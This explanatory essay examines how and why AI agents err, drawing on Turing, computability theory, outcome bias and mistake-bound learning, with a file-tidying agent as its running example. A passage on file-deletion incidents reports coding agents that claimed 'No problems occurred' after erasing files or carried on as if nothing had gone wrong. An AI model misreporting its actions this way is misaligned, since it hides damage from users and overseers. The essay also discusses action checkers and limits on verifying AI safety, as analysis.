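# Should an AI system be permitted to err? Mistakes, impulsive action and the checking of actions in learning agents

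## What does it mean for a machine to make a mistake?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. Chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that run commands on a person's computer are all agents in this sense. All of them make mistakes, and the question of how freely an intelligent machine should be allowed to make them is about as old as the electronic computer. It has become more pressing as systems that once only gave answers have begun to act, because people can't ignore a wrong action the way they can ignore a wrong answer.

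Suppose an agent tidies a company's shared files. It can leave each file in place, move it to another folder, archive it where staff can still retrieve it, or delete it. The agent works through about 200,000 files overnight, and it can go wrong in several different ways.

One kind of mistake is a software fault. The engineers specified that the agent should copy a file, compare the copy with the original and only then delete the original. Because of a bug, the agent skips the comparison whenever the disk is full, and it loses a budget spreadsheet.

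An agent can also make a mistake when its software runs as specified but it has a false belief, where "belief" means only the information on which its choice rests. For example, it might delete a live folder because its records list that folder as a spare copy. Something similar seems to have happened in September 2026. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that a developer wrote, in a Reddit post since deleted, that the coding agent Claude Code had erased 48,218 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent treated the project's Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders kept elsewhere, as ordinary folders and followed them into the live working files. The story rests on one person's account, but a false belief about where the files were would explain it without any fault in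 the delete command.

A third possibility is a deliberate trial that turns out badly. The agent has no evidence on whether anyone still uses the invoices from 2019, so it archives them to see whether anyone complains. The auditors complain on the morning of their visit. This kind of trial is called exploration, which means trying an action that does not look best now in order to learn its effects.

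Last, the agent may be impulsive, which means acting on the first or strongest proposal when further thought or a check would have been worthwhile. For example, it may delete a file called contract_OLD because of its name, when the file's properties would have shown that someone opened it that afternoon. Ordinary requests offer plenty of chances to make this mistake. In one task from *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of agents that operate computers, the user wants to restore a deleted poster from the Trash, but the Desktop already holds an older poster with the same name. An agent that doesn't check the Desktop first may overwrite the older poster while doing just what the user asked, when it could have kept both files.

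### Policies, rewards and feedback

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In the usual notation, π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. For the file agent, s consists of a file's name, size, owner and the date it was last opened, and a is leave, move, archive or delete.

A reward is a number that scores the outcome of an action. Suppose the engineers give the agent +1 for deleting a file that nobody needs, −200 for deleting one that somebody needs, and 0 for leaving a file alone. A good policy is then one with a high expected total reward. These rewards only approximate what the company wants, and choosing them carelessly can itself cause damage. If the engineers rewarded only freed disk space, the best policy would be to delete everything.

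Learning from feedback means changing the policy in response to results. In a simple version the agent keeps an estimate of the reward to expect from each action on each kind of file, and after acting it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward that came:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The step size α is a number between 0 and 1. Agents built on language models can also learn in a looser sense, without any change to the model, by reading the results of earlier commands or the notes they wrote after earlier runs.

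### Working as designed, and wrong

The standard terms for the difference between the bug and the mislabelled folder go back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In an error of functioning, a machine does not do what its design specifies, while in an error of conclusion, it works as designed but produces a false output. Errors of conclusion can arise only when outputs have a meaning. A pattern of voltages is neither true nor false, but the statement "this folder is a spare copy" can be false even when the machine that produced it is working as designed.

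A machine in working order can still make a mistake, because working properly and being right are different standards. Suppose the file agent follows the rule that nobody needs a file that has been unopened for five years, and the rule holds for 199 in 200 such files. If the agent applies the rule flawlessly to 200,000 of these files, it will be wrong about roughly 1,000 of them. The agent has no fault to repair, so only more evidence or a better rule would help.

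The line between the two kinds of error depends on what counts as the design. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, argue that a copy of a program cannot malfunction the way a worn brake can. Their example is a short program for computing factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24). If the programmer writes a sum in place of the product, the computer carries out the code faithfully and returns 11. In their terms, the program works correctly for an unintended design. By that reasoning, the bug that lost the spreadsheet was not a malfunction either, since the machine executed the code as written. It is still an error of functioning if the standard is the engineers' specification, which is the more useful standard for anyone deciding what to fix.

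Even this is hard to apply to learned systems, because nobody writes a full specification for them. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, point out that a trained model's function emerges from its training data, so they sort its errors differently. Errors of design lie in the data or the training procedure. Errors of prediction are outputs that do not match the truth. Errors of justification are right outputs reached for the wrong reasons, and their example is a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. A file agent might likewise delete the right files for months because their names contain "copy", then delete the copyright agreements for the same reason. The fault would not show in its record before then, which is a reason not to equate a run of good results with sound judgement.

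### Good decisions and bad outcomes

With the rewards above, suppose that the agent can only delete a file or leave it, and that on all the available evidence there is a one in 1,000 chance that somebody needs the file. Deleting it has an expected reward of 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 200, or about 0.8, and leaving it earns 0. Deleting is therefore the better choice, although it ends badly one time in 1,000. If the chance is one in ten instead, the expected reward of deleting falls to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 200 = −19.1, so deleting is reckless even though it ends well nine times out of ten.

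People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, though the physician knew the same things in both versions. The finding has held up in larger samples. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the bias even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey dataset of over 2,000 people, a version of the heart question received average ratings of 1.66 after success and 0.88 after death.

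Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be evidence of how good a choice was. If a judge does not know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some sign of a bad choice. People can also use outcomes to learn the probabilities relevant to later decisions of the same kind, just as they can learn about an unfamiliar deck by drawing cards from it. But a single outcome cannot show that a choice was wrong when the odds were already clear. People who test AI systems face the same problem. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess decision-making in language models, notes that listing the correct choices is often impractical, while a score based on results alone "measures the wrong thing".

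A learning agent in a sense judges its own actions, so the confusion can affect its policy. Suppose the file agent's estimate for deleting low-risk files is 0.8, which is about right, and α is 0.1. After one unlucky deletion, the estimate becomes 0.8 + 0.1 × (−200 − 0.8), or about −19.3. The agent then stops deleting any such files, so it gathers no experience that could correct the estimate.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) found a similar effect in agents that learn from written notes. The experiment used 256 invented office tasks, each with two interchangeable tools and a log of several hundred past runs showing that one tool was clearly more reliable. In a scripted earlier run, the better tool failed by chance. A language model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model, given the log and the lesson, chose a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the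 new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, against 0.4% when the note was about something irrelevant. The effect was largest, at 18 percentage points, where the log left open whether one failure made another more likely. Some of those choices are defensible, because a recent failure might point to a current fault. But an effect of about 4 points remained where the log stated that failures were independent, and in those tasks choosing the worse tool was clearly an error. The effect also varied widely between models, and Nakayashiki could rule out an average effect as large as 10 points for five of the 11.

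### False statements, harmful actions and undoing

An action is harmful if its result is worse than that of doing nothing, whatever caused the agent to choose it. Luck can therefore make a sensible deletion harmful or a reckless one harmless.

Making a false statement is different from taking a harmful action. If the file agent wrongly reports that a folder is a spare copy and does nothing more, every file is still there. An agent can also describe a payroll ledger accurately and then delete it. But the two often occur together, and a false statement can make a harmful action worse by hiding it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one, the agent announced "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In 68% of the cases of actual harm or demonstrated attack where the agent's reaction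 was reported, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

A harmful action matters much more if no one can reverse it. An action is irreversible if the agent and its operators cannot undo its effects without unreasonable effort or expense. The same command can be reversible in one case and irreversible in another. In November 2026 a law professor, William Baude, warned that a Claude agent had deleted a year of lecture notes and a syllabus while renumbering pages. The files were later recovered through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. For the developer with the Windows junctions, the damage extended to the project's stored history, which SC Media UK reported was unrecoverable.

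Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the losses were recoverable, 40% were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to put right, and 31% were easy to fix. People post about disasters more readily than about near misses, so these figures describe reported accidents rather than an agent's ordinary work. Some effects can't be reversed from a backup. For example, restoring a file that held a leaked password doesn't make the password secret again.

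### Propose, check, execute, learn

The file agent handles each file in four steps. First, the policy proposes an action, such as deleting contract_OLD. An action check then tests the proposal and can allow it, block it, replace it with a milder action such as archiving, or refer it to a person. If the action passes, the software executes it. Finally, the agent receives the result and may change its estimates or notes before the next proposal.

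Agents built on language models already work roughly this way. Zhong and colleagues describe how the model outputs a structured request to use a tool, and a surrounding program called the harness may ask the user for approval before it runs the request and returns the result to the model. A session can include hundreds of these rounds. The proposer is the part that suggests an action, and the checker is the part or person that tests it. How to build a good checker depends heavily on whether the system has a usable model of its world.

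A check would help with some of the mishaps in the company's files more than others. It works well against haste, because the checker looks at the opening date, which the proposer failed to do. It catches the mislabelled folder only if the checker has another source of information, since a checker that reads the same wrong record will approve the same deletion. It cannot stop the bug, which occurs during execution, after a good proposal has been approved. In the case of the archived invoices, a checker that blocked every action with uncertain effects would also prevent the agent from finding out what those effects are. The checker can also make mistakes of its own, either by allowing a harmful action (a miss) or by blocking a harmless one (a false alarm).

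### Three meanings of "permitted to err"

Whether a machine should be permitted to err involves three questions. The first is whether the error was avoidable, meaning that an agent with the same information and time could have done better. The bug and the hasty deletion were probably avoidable. When a rule holds for 199 files in 200, the error on the remaining file may be unavoidable unless more evidence is available.

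Whether an error is useful is a separate question. An error is useful if the agent learns something from it that it could not have learned with less harm. The agent did learn from archiving the invoices that the auditors use them. The engineers may have learned something about their code from the lost spreadsheet, but the agent learned nothing about which files people need.

The remaining question is whether an error is acceptable, which depends on who is harmed, whether they can undo the damage and what it would have taken to prevent the error. The answers to the other two questions don't settle this one. Deleting the only copy of a contract to see whether anyone complains would be informative, but no company should accept it. A company might willingly accept misfiled holiday photos, even if a human reviewer could easily have prevented the error, because the reviewer would cost more than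 the misfiling.

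## Why did Turing think an intelligent machine must be allowed to make mistakes?

Turing linked intelligence with error before he had a computer to test the idea on. In 1945 he joined Britain's National Physical Laboratory to design one, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE). In his proposal for it, he used chess as an example and wrote that it seemed possible to make a machine display intelligence "at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes". He returned to the idea in four texts over the next six years, all of which appear with commentary in *The Essential Turing*, edited by Copeland (2004).

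### "Fair play" for machines

Near the end of his lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, Turing took up the common belief that a computer can only do what people tell it. He said people had used computers that way so far, but they could also give a machine instructions that sometimes rewrote themselves. The instructions might eventually change beyond recognition while the machine still did worthwhile calculations. Turing compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from a master but added much more, and he thought people would have to call such a machine intelligent.

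He then raised an objection based on logicians' proof that, for certain systems of logic, no machine can sort every formula correctly into provable and unprovable. A machine built for the job will sometimes fail to answer, whereas a human mathematician would look for a new method of proof and ought eventually to reach a decision.

Turing replied that this comparison with mathematicians held the machine to a harsher standard. Engineers could make it give an occasional wrong answer instead of none. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, but their colleagues overlook this and give them another chance. He asked for the same "fair play" for machines, and concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He said that several theorems came close to proving this, but that they left open how much intelligence a machine might show if nobody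 expected it to be infallible.

In the same lecture he was strict about other errors. He wanted programs for the ACE to keep testing equations that must hold if all is well, and to stop and display a code whenever a test failed. He also wanted mathematicians to prove limits on the errors in its calculations, because a computer lacks the common sense that tells a person roughly how accurate an answer is. His leniency applied to blunders made while trying something new, not to errors caused by faulty circuits.

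### Why no program can always be right

Turing had proved one of the theorems himself in 1936. Its best-known form today is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will stop. Running the program answers the question if it stops, but a program still running after a year may stop later or run forever.

Suppose someone claims to have a program H that always gets this right. H takes the text of any program and an input, and outputs either "stops" or "runs forever". We can use H to build another program, D, which works like this:

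1. D takes the text of some program P.
2. D runs H to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text.
3. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops at once.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever", so H is wrong either way. If H never outputs anything, D waits forever, and H has failed to give the right answer, which was "runs forever". This argument doesn't depend on how H works, so every program that attempts the job gives a wrong answer or no answer in at least one case.

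The logician Kurt Gödel had published a related result in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a claim and its opposite. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains that any consistent formal system able to prove a moderate amount of number theory is incomplete, meaning there is at least one true mathematical claim it cannot prove.

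A version of Gödel's result follows from the halting problem. If a formal system proved only truths and could settle whether any given program stops, a computer could go through all possible proofs until it found one that the program stops or one that it doesn't. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so any formal system that proves only truths must leave some truth about a program unproved.

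### Gauss's shortcut

In "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for the laboratory, Turing listed these theorems among five reasons people gave for thinking machines could not be intelligent. He answered that the objection assumes the machine must not make mistakes, and that intelligence does not require this.

Turing's example was a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a schoolboy. The teacher asks for the sum 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54, and Gauss immediately writes down 483. Presumably he has noticed that the numbers rise in equal steps and multiplied their average, 34.5, by the number of terms, 14. Turing then imagines that after several such sums the teacher sets 23 + 34 + 45 + … + 100 + 112 + 122 + … + 199, which has 112 where the pattern would give 111. If Gauss doesn't notice, his shortcut gives 1,887 instead of 1,888. The less intelligent children, who add the numbers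 one at a time, would probably not make that mistake.

The shortcut saves work because Gauss doesn't have to look closely at every number, which is also why he misses the number that breaks the pattern. But the error isn't what makes him intelligent. A more careful Gauss might have scanned the list first and lost only a few seconds.

Turing also wrote in the report that a mind needs both discipline and initiative. Discipline is the ability to carry out instructions exactly, and a computer has it in extreme form. He defined initiative only as whatever else intelligence requires, but he expected much of it to consist of searching. Many problems amount to finding a number with some property. If the number represents a program, it would normally be more than 300 digits long. A machine can't try every number of that size, so it has to choose where to look, and it may choose badly.

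He described two ways to get both qualities. Engineers could start with an ordinary computer and let it make more and more of its own choices. Or they could start with an "unorganised machine", built largely at random or with most of its instructions missing, and train it. He tried the second approach with pencil and paper. Whenever the machine reached a situation for which it had no instruction, it picked one at random and recorded it as tentative. A "pain" signal cancelled all the tentative entries, and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. The machine therefore learned by making choices that might be wrong. Turing trained one to work as a general-purpose computer, though he admitted the method was not much like teaching a child.

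### The child machine

"Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (Turing, 1950) proposed what people now call the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing considered the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes, and asked, "Are they any the worse for that?" He pointed out that a machine could deliberately put mistakes into its arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would give it away. These mistakes would be tricks, because the machine would already have the right answer.

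Turing's more serious answer was to distinguish errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. A machine that draws general conclusions from a limited set of observations must be expected to get some of them wrong, even if nothing in it is broken. This reason doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem. How many mistakes a learner has to make is a separate mathematical question.

The paper also proposed writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it. Rewards and punishments alone convey very little information, so the teacher would also need to give instructions in some language. Turing remarked that a learnt process never produces a completely certain result, because if it did, it could not be unlearnt. No teacher could correct a machine that was unable to depart from what it had learnt. He described intelligent behaviour as a departure from complete discipline, but one too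 slight to make the behaviour random.

Some randomness could still be useful in a search. Turing's example was to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, either by counting up from 51 or by picking numbers at random. The only solution is 81, which counting reaches on the 31st try, while random picking would take about 150 tries on average. Turing's case for randomness was stronger where there are many good solutions and a systematic search might begin in a long stretch with none. He thought this was usual in learning.

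Turing made his boldest statement about error in "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in about 1951. He said that the danger of making mistakes is "an unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's power to hit on new methods. His evidence was that the most reliable people don't usually find really new methods. That may be true of people, but it may not apply to machines, which can try many unlikely ideas and check each one.

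Turing set conditions on the machine's mistakes. It would have to make true statements more often than false ones. He said a machine that eventually printed every possible statement would be worthless, because it would be wrong about as often as it was right. A machine would also reveal itself as a machine if it kept repeating the same mistake and nobody could argue it out of doing so.

### Does the argument work?

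Turing never set the argument out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. For some kinds of question, such as whether a program stops, no program gives the right answer every time.
2. A machine that faces such questions must therefore leave some unanswered or get some wrong.
3. An intelligent being that has no sure method for a question will try methods that might fail.
4. A machine that must never be wrong cannot try such methods.
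5. So a machine that must never be wrong cannot be intelligent.

The claims about programs are theorems, while the claim about what intelligence involves is a plausible description of how mathematicians work. The argument is weakest in claiming that a machine that must never be wrong cannot try uncertain methods, since such a machine could try them and not report the failures.

A simple way to do this is abstention, which means declining to answer or act when unsure. For example, a program could run any other program for a million steps, output "stops" if it has stopped, and otherwise output "don't know". It would never be wrong, and it would be quite useful. A more inventive machine could guess at proofs by any method and output only those that passed a check.

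*The Mathematical Objection* (Copeland, 2008) quotes a letter from about 1940 in which Turing told the mathematician Max Newman that people come upon a possible proof first and verify it afterwards, "checking up to see that it is right". A machine that did the same might make thousands of mistakes during its search and none in the theorems it published. Turing's conclusion that an intelligent machine must be allowed to make mistakes therefore holds if the machine would otherwise be forbidden to try anything uncertain, but it doesn't follow if the machine is only forbidden to assert what it hasn't verified.

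A machine that abstains will miss some truths. Turing told Newman that no single system of logic covers all possible methods of proof, so people need many methods of checking. The loss from abstaining is much greater outside mathematics. The file agent can't prove that nobody will ever need a particular invoice, and a doctor can't prove a diagnosis. If they had to be certain before giving an opinion, they would hardly ever give one. For most of what people want from an intelligent machine, Turing's best reason for tolerating mistakes is that evidence is limited, and the theorems about logic add little.

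Failing to answer a question is not always a sign of low intelligence either. In the 1951 talk, Turing conceded that a machine that works on a question forever without answering it is not so different from the mathematicians who had spent hundreds of years on Fermat's last theorem.

Allowing a machine to make mistakes isn't enough to make it intelligent. Someone who tossed a coin to decide whether programs stop would make many mistakes, and so would a machine that only typed "0 = 1", which was one of Turing's own examples. Letting a machine be wrong removes one obstacle to intelligence, but someone still has to find a method that is right often enough to be useful.

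### Lucas, Penrose and the infallible mathematician

Others have used the same theorems to argue that the human mind is not a machine. The logician Emil Post had the idea as early as 1921. The best-known versions are by the philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in books from 1989 and 1994.

The argument begins with the assumption that a mathematician can prove exactly what some machine M can prove. Gödel's method then produces a statement that M cannot prove if M is consistent. But the mathematician can see that the statement is true and so can do something that M can't, which contradicts the assumption.

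But the mathematician can see that the statement is true only by knowing that M is consistent. Since M is supposed to match the mathematician's own reasoning, the mathematician would have to know that this reasoning never leads to a contradiction. Mathematicians make mistakes, so it is doubtful that any of them knows this. Turing wrote in 1950 that people give too many wrong answers themselves to feel very pleased when a machine gives one. He added that a person who catches a machine out this way has beaten only that machine, and that another might be cleverer still.

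Gödel thought his theorem left open whether the mind is a machine. In remarks that Copeland quotes, he allowed that there might be a theorem-proving machine equal to human mathematical intuition, although nobody could prove that it was equal, or even that all its theorems were correct. To conclude that the mind is not a machine, he needed the further premise that there is no question about numbers the human mind cannot settle. Turing noted in 1950 that people had asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits.

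Penrose's argument concerns conclusions that mathematicians regard as unassailable, not careless slips. He marks these conclusions with a star symbol, which the computer scientist Drew McDermott borrowed for the title of a hostile review, *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong* (1995). Penrose concludes that mathematicians are not using a "knowably sound" algorithm, meaning a procedure they could know to be free of error. Turing could have accepted that, because it would be true if mathematicians used a procedure that was sometimes wrong, or one that was always right but that nobody could know to be so.

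Penrose also admitted that the argument works almost unchanged against imaginary computers with a black box that solves the halting problem. Copeland objects that the argument would then rule out one account of the mind after another, including any that Penrose might prefer.

On Copeland's reading, Turing's own answer was that a mind is equivalent to different machines at different stages of its development. Each stage has questions it can't answer, but learning turns it into another machine that may answer them. This explains why Turing kept moving from logic to education. But learning doesn't remove the limit, because if a single program generates the whole series of machines, the theorems apply to that program too.

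### A recent version of the theorem

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, turned this line of thought into a theorem that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. In their definitions, a system either solves a problem or abstains. It is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, and a group of people trust it if they all assume that it is accurate. It is human-level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

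Panigrahy and Sharan's main example is a system A that judges whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it stops on every input. They construct a program G that runs A on G's own text. G loops forever if A outputs "well-behaved" and stops otherwise.

If A outputs "well-behaved" for G, then A is wrong, because G loops. An accurate A must therefore output something else, such as "don't know". In that case G stops, so it is well-behaved. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore prove that G is well-behaved, but A can never output that. This simple version assumes that A always finishes. The full proof avoids the assumption by having the program inspect written records of A's possible runs.

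The theorem shows a drawback of abstention, since an accurate system must abstain on a problem that the people who trust it find easy. It also avoids the weak step in Lucas's argument, because people assume that A is accurate and need no special insight into whether it is. If they are mistaken, their proof about G fails.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result in two ways that make it harder to dismiss as a puzzle about infinity. The first concerns whether a program stops within a time limit T. For any T, there is a program with a short proof that it doesn't stop in time, but an accurate system can't give that answer unless it runs for almost as long as T. In the second, the system may give answers with probabilities that are off by up to 0.25. There is still a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99, but on which the system always abstains.

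The result still depends heavily on strict definitions. A system that gives one wrong answer in a trillion does not count as accurate, so the main theorem doesn't apply to it. Even the looser standard has to hold for each program separately, whereas weather forecasters count as well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. A system also counts as human-level only if it can solve every problem that some human can solve, which no individual mathematician could do.

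The same trick works on people. Suppose a program waits for Alice to type her verdict on it, then loops forever if she types "well-behaved" and otherwise stops. Alice can't correctly type "well-behaved", though her friends can see that the program will stop if she types anything else. Philosophers make a similar point against Lucas with the Whiteley sentence, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence."

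Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their result concerns the worst case and that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They reply that retraining A to handle G only produces a new system with a new G. That is right, but it doesn't show how many useful problems an accurate system would have to give up. The proof only guarantees that there is at least one.

### From false answers to harmful actions

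Turing called for fair play in testing a machine's intelligence, where the only consequence of a wrong answer is that the examiner must ask another question. His argument supports letting machines say false things, but it does not by itself justify letting them act on those things.

Turing seems to have seen some of the difference. The 1948 report distinguishes "controlling" machinery, such as a telephone, which only handles information, from "active" machinery, such as a bulldozer, which is meant to have a physical effect. He said he was mainly concerned with the controlling kind. He did consider building a machine with cameras, microphones and wheels and letting it roam the countryside to find things out for itself, but he noted that "the danger to the ordinary citizen would be serious". He rejected the plan mainly because he thought it too slow and impracticable, and suggested starting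 with subjects such as chess, languages, cryptography and mathematics, in most of which a mistake does little harm.

Mistakes in training were also easy to undo. In the 1951 talk, Turing imagined a schoolmaster teaching the machine while a mechanic kept it in working order. If the mechanic suspected a fault, he could return the machine to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons. This would restore the machine's memory but would not repair anything the machine had broken since then.

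Yet the child machine of Turing's 1950 paper would have acted on its conclusions without further checks. Its memory would include "imperatives", and it would automatically carry out any imperative it classed as well established. If the teacher said "Do your homework now", and the machine had also accepted that everything the teacher says is true, it would start its homework. Turing said that its reasoning need not satisfy the strictest logicians. He suggested that other imperatives could keep it out of trouble, much as the advice not to go too near the edge can keep a person from falling off a cliff.

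This is harmless for homework. But a file agent built the same way might wrongly conclude that a live folder was a spare copy and, having been instructed to delete spare copies, delete it. Nothing would stop the mistaken conclusion from leading to a harmful action. A learnt warning might help, but the machine could be wrong about the warning too. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky later gave inhibiting bad actions a much larger part in his account of how minds work.

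In one respect, harmful actions are easier to avoid than false statements. An agent that says whether anyone needs a file has to get the answer right, but it can act sensibly without knowing the answer, by leaving the file alone or archiving it. A machine can often avoid harm by doing less, provided that doing less is safe, though it also gets less done.

The same trade-off appears when the machine's job is to check other programs. Panigrahy and Sharan call a program harmless if it never enters any of the harmful states specified in advance. They prove that an accurate and trusted checker must fail to recognise some harmless program, even though people who trust the checker can prove that the program is harmless. The program in their proof runs the checker on itself and does harm only if the checker approves it. A checker that blocks every program it can't classify will never let a harmful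 one through, but it will also block some harmless ones.

It is also difficult to guarantee the safety of machines that rewrite their own instructions, like the one in Turing's 1947 lecture. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no algorithm can preserve a guarantee of safety through every change that a general system makes to itself. According to the paper, having a second general system supervise the first doesn't help, because the supervisor needs a guarantee of its own. Undecidability results like this rule out a procedure that settles every case, but engineers can still accept only the changes that they can prove safe. Turing's pupil would then have to give up some harmless improvements because nobody could prove them safe beforehand.

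## Does learning require mistakes?

Turing expected a machine that generalises from limited evidence to make some mistakes, but he did not work out how many. Later researchers calculated this for some simple kinds of learner. The number depends heavily on what the learner may do when it is unsure and on whether anyone tells it the right answer afterwards.

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, studied a learner that makes a long series of yes-or-no predictions. In each round it receives a description of one case, makes a prediction and finds out whether the prediction was right. It gets no practice period, so mistakes count from the first round. Littlestone judged a learning method by the largest number of mistakes it could make, even if an adversary picked the cases to cause mistakes.

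### The halving algorithm

Suppose the file agent has to predict whether staff still need each file. Its designers have given it 1,024 candidate rules, such as "staff need every spreadsheet they opened this year", and exactly one of the rules is right about every file. The halving algorithm works like this:

1. Keep a list of the rules that have been right about every file so far.
2. For each new file, count how many rules on the list give each answer, and predict the majority's answer.
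3. When the true answer arrives, cross off every rule that was wrong.

Whenever the agent makes a mistake, at least half of the rules on the list were wrong too, so the list shrinks by at least half. After one mistake no more than 512 rules remain, after two no more than 256, and after ten only the right rule is left. The agent therefore makes at most 10 mistakes, however many files it sees. In general the limit is the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules, rounded down, so a million rules would raise it only to 19.

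For some sets of rules, no method can guarantee fewer mistakes. Suppose the company has ten types of file, and staff need either every file of a given type or none of them, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. An adversary can show the agent one file of each type and declare all ten predictions wrong, because one of the combinations will always fit those answers. (An agent that tossed a coin for each new type would average five mistakes, since the adversary could not foresee its predictions.) Littlestone used such adversaries to find the smallest number of mistakes that a predictable learner can guarantee for any finite set of rules.

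Other sets of 1,024 rules are much easier to learn. If staff need exactly one file out of 1,024, the agent can predict "not needed" every time until it is wrong, and it learns from that single mistake which file they need.

The guarantee limits how many mistakes the agent makes but not when it makes them. The agent might see thousands of easy files and make its tenth mistake years later, so a long run of success does not prove it has found the right rule. The guarantee also fails if none of the candidate rules is right about every file. And counting every rule's answer takes too long when there are very many rules. Littlestone's main result was a faster method for problems where most features of each case are irrelevant. The number of mistakes it makes grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features.

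### Saying "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a stricter standard. The learner may answer "I don't know" and is then given the right answer, but a single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure. The aim is to say "I don't know" as few times as possible.

In a simple method called enumeration, the agent answers only when all the remaining rules agree. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one rule, because when rules disagree, at least one must be wrong. But it may eliminate only one, so with 1,024 rules the agent may have to say "I don't know" 1,023 times.

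The worst case is the company that needs one file out of 1,024. The next file could always be the one, so the agent has to keep asking, whereas an agent allowed to guess makes one mistake. But with the ten types of file, enumeration needs only ten questions, because each answer settles a whole type and halves the list.

Knowing something about the structure of a problem can greatly reduce the number of questions a learner has to ask. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. Ten patrons can form 1,024 groups, and an owner who treated each group as a separate question might have to see all of them before being able to predict every fight. But if the owner knows that there is one instigator and one peacemaker, there are only 90 possible pairs, so 89 questions are enough.

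Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, worked out what happens between the two extremes. Their results give these limits for 1,024 rules:

| Mistakes allowed | Most "I don't know" answers needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | about 45 |
| 2 | about 30 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 |

Allowing a single mistake makes by far the biggest difference. In the simplest version of the method, the agent gives the majority answer if fewer than 32 rules disagree with it, and otherwise says "I don't know". Each "I don't know" removes at least 32 rules, so the agent can say it at most 32 times. If the majority answer is wrong, fewer than 32 rules are left, and the agent can finish by enumeration, which removes at least one rule per "I don't know". The agent therefore says "I don't know" about 64 times at worst, and adjusting the cut-off as the list shrinks reduces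 this to about 45.

The best plan depends on how many points the agent loses for each mistake and each question. Suppose it loses 200 points for a mistake, as it did for wrongly deleting a file in the first example, and one point for the staff time each question takes. At worst, an agent that never asks loses 2,000 points, one that never errs loses 1,023, and one that may err once loses about 245. If the agent lost 10,000 points for a mistake instead, it would do better to ask all 1,023 questions.

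This kind of learning doesn't require mistakes, because the agent learns from the right answer, and making a mistake is only one way to get it. Even the halving algorithm crosses off rules after correct predictions. But a learner that must never be wrong may need far more help, and it needs someone who already knows the answers.

The answers in these examples are also always reliable, which matters because a learner can't be certain when results depend partly on chance. Li and colleagues therefore allow their learner a small probability of failing. For example, their bound for learning how often a biased coin lands heads to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, is about 740 tosses. The learner has to say "I don't know" until it has seen them all.

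### When the learner sees only the results of its own actions

Predictions are easier to learn from than actions. An agent that predicts whether staff need a file finds out whether it was right, but an agent that acts sees only the result of the action it chose, so it may never discover that another action would have been better.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that repeatedly travels across a network by one of three routes. The cost of each stretch depends on three features, and the agent doesn't know how much weight each feature carries. The top route costs 12 and the middle route 13. The agent tries the middle route first because it has the fewest stretches, then picks weights that fit the costs it has seen. These weights predict the middle route's cost correctly but overestimate the top route's cost as 14, so the agent keeps taking the middle route. Its predictions for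 that route are always correct, so it never has a reason to try another.

An agent that kept track of what it knew would notice that its experience gave it no information about one stretch of the top route. Li and colleagues suggest that it should provisionally assume such a stretch carries no penalty, which gives the agent a reason to explore it.

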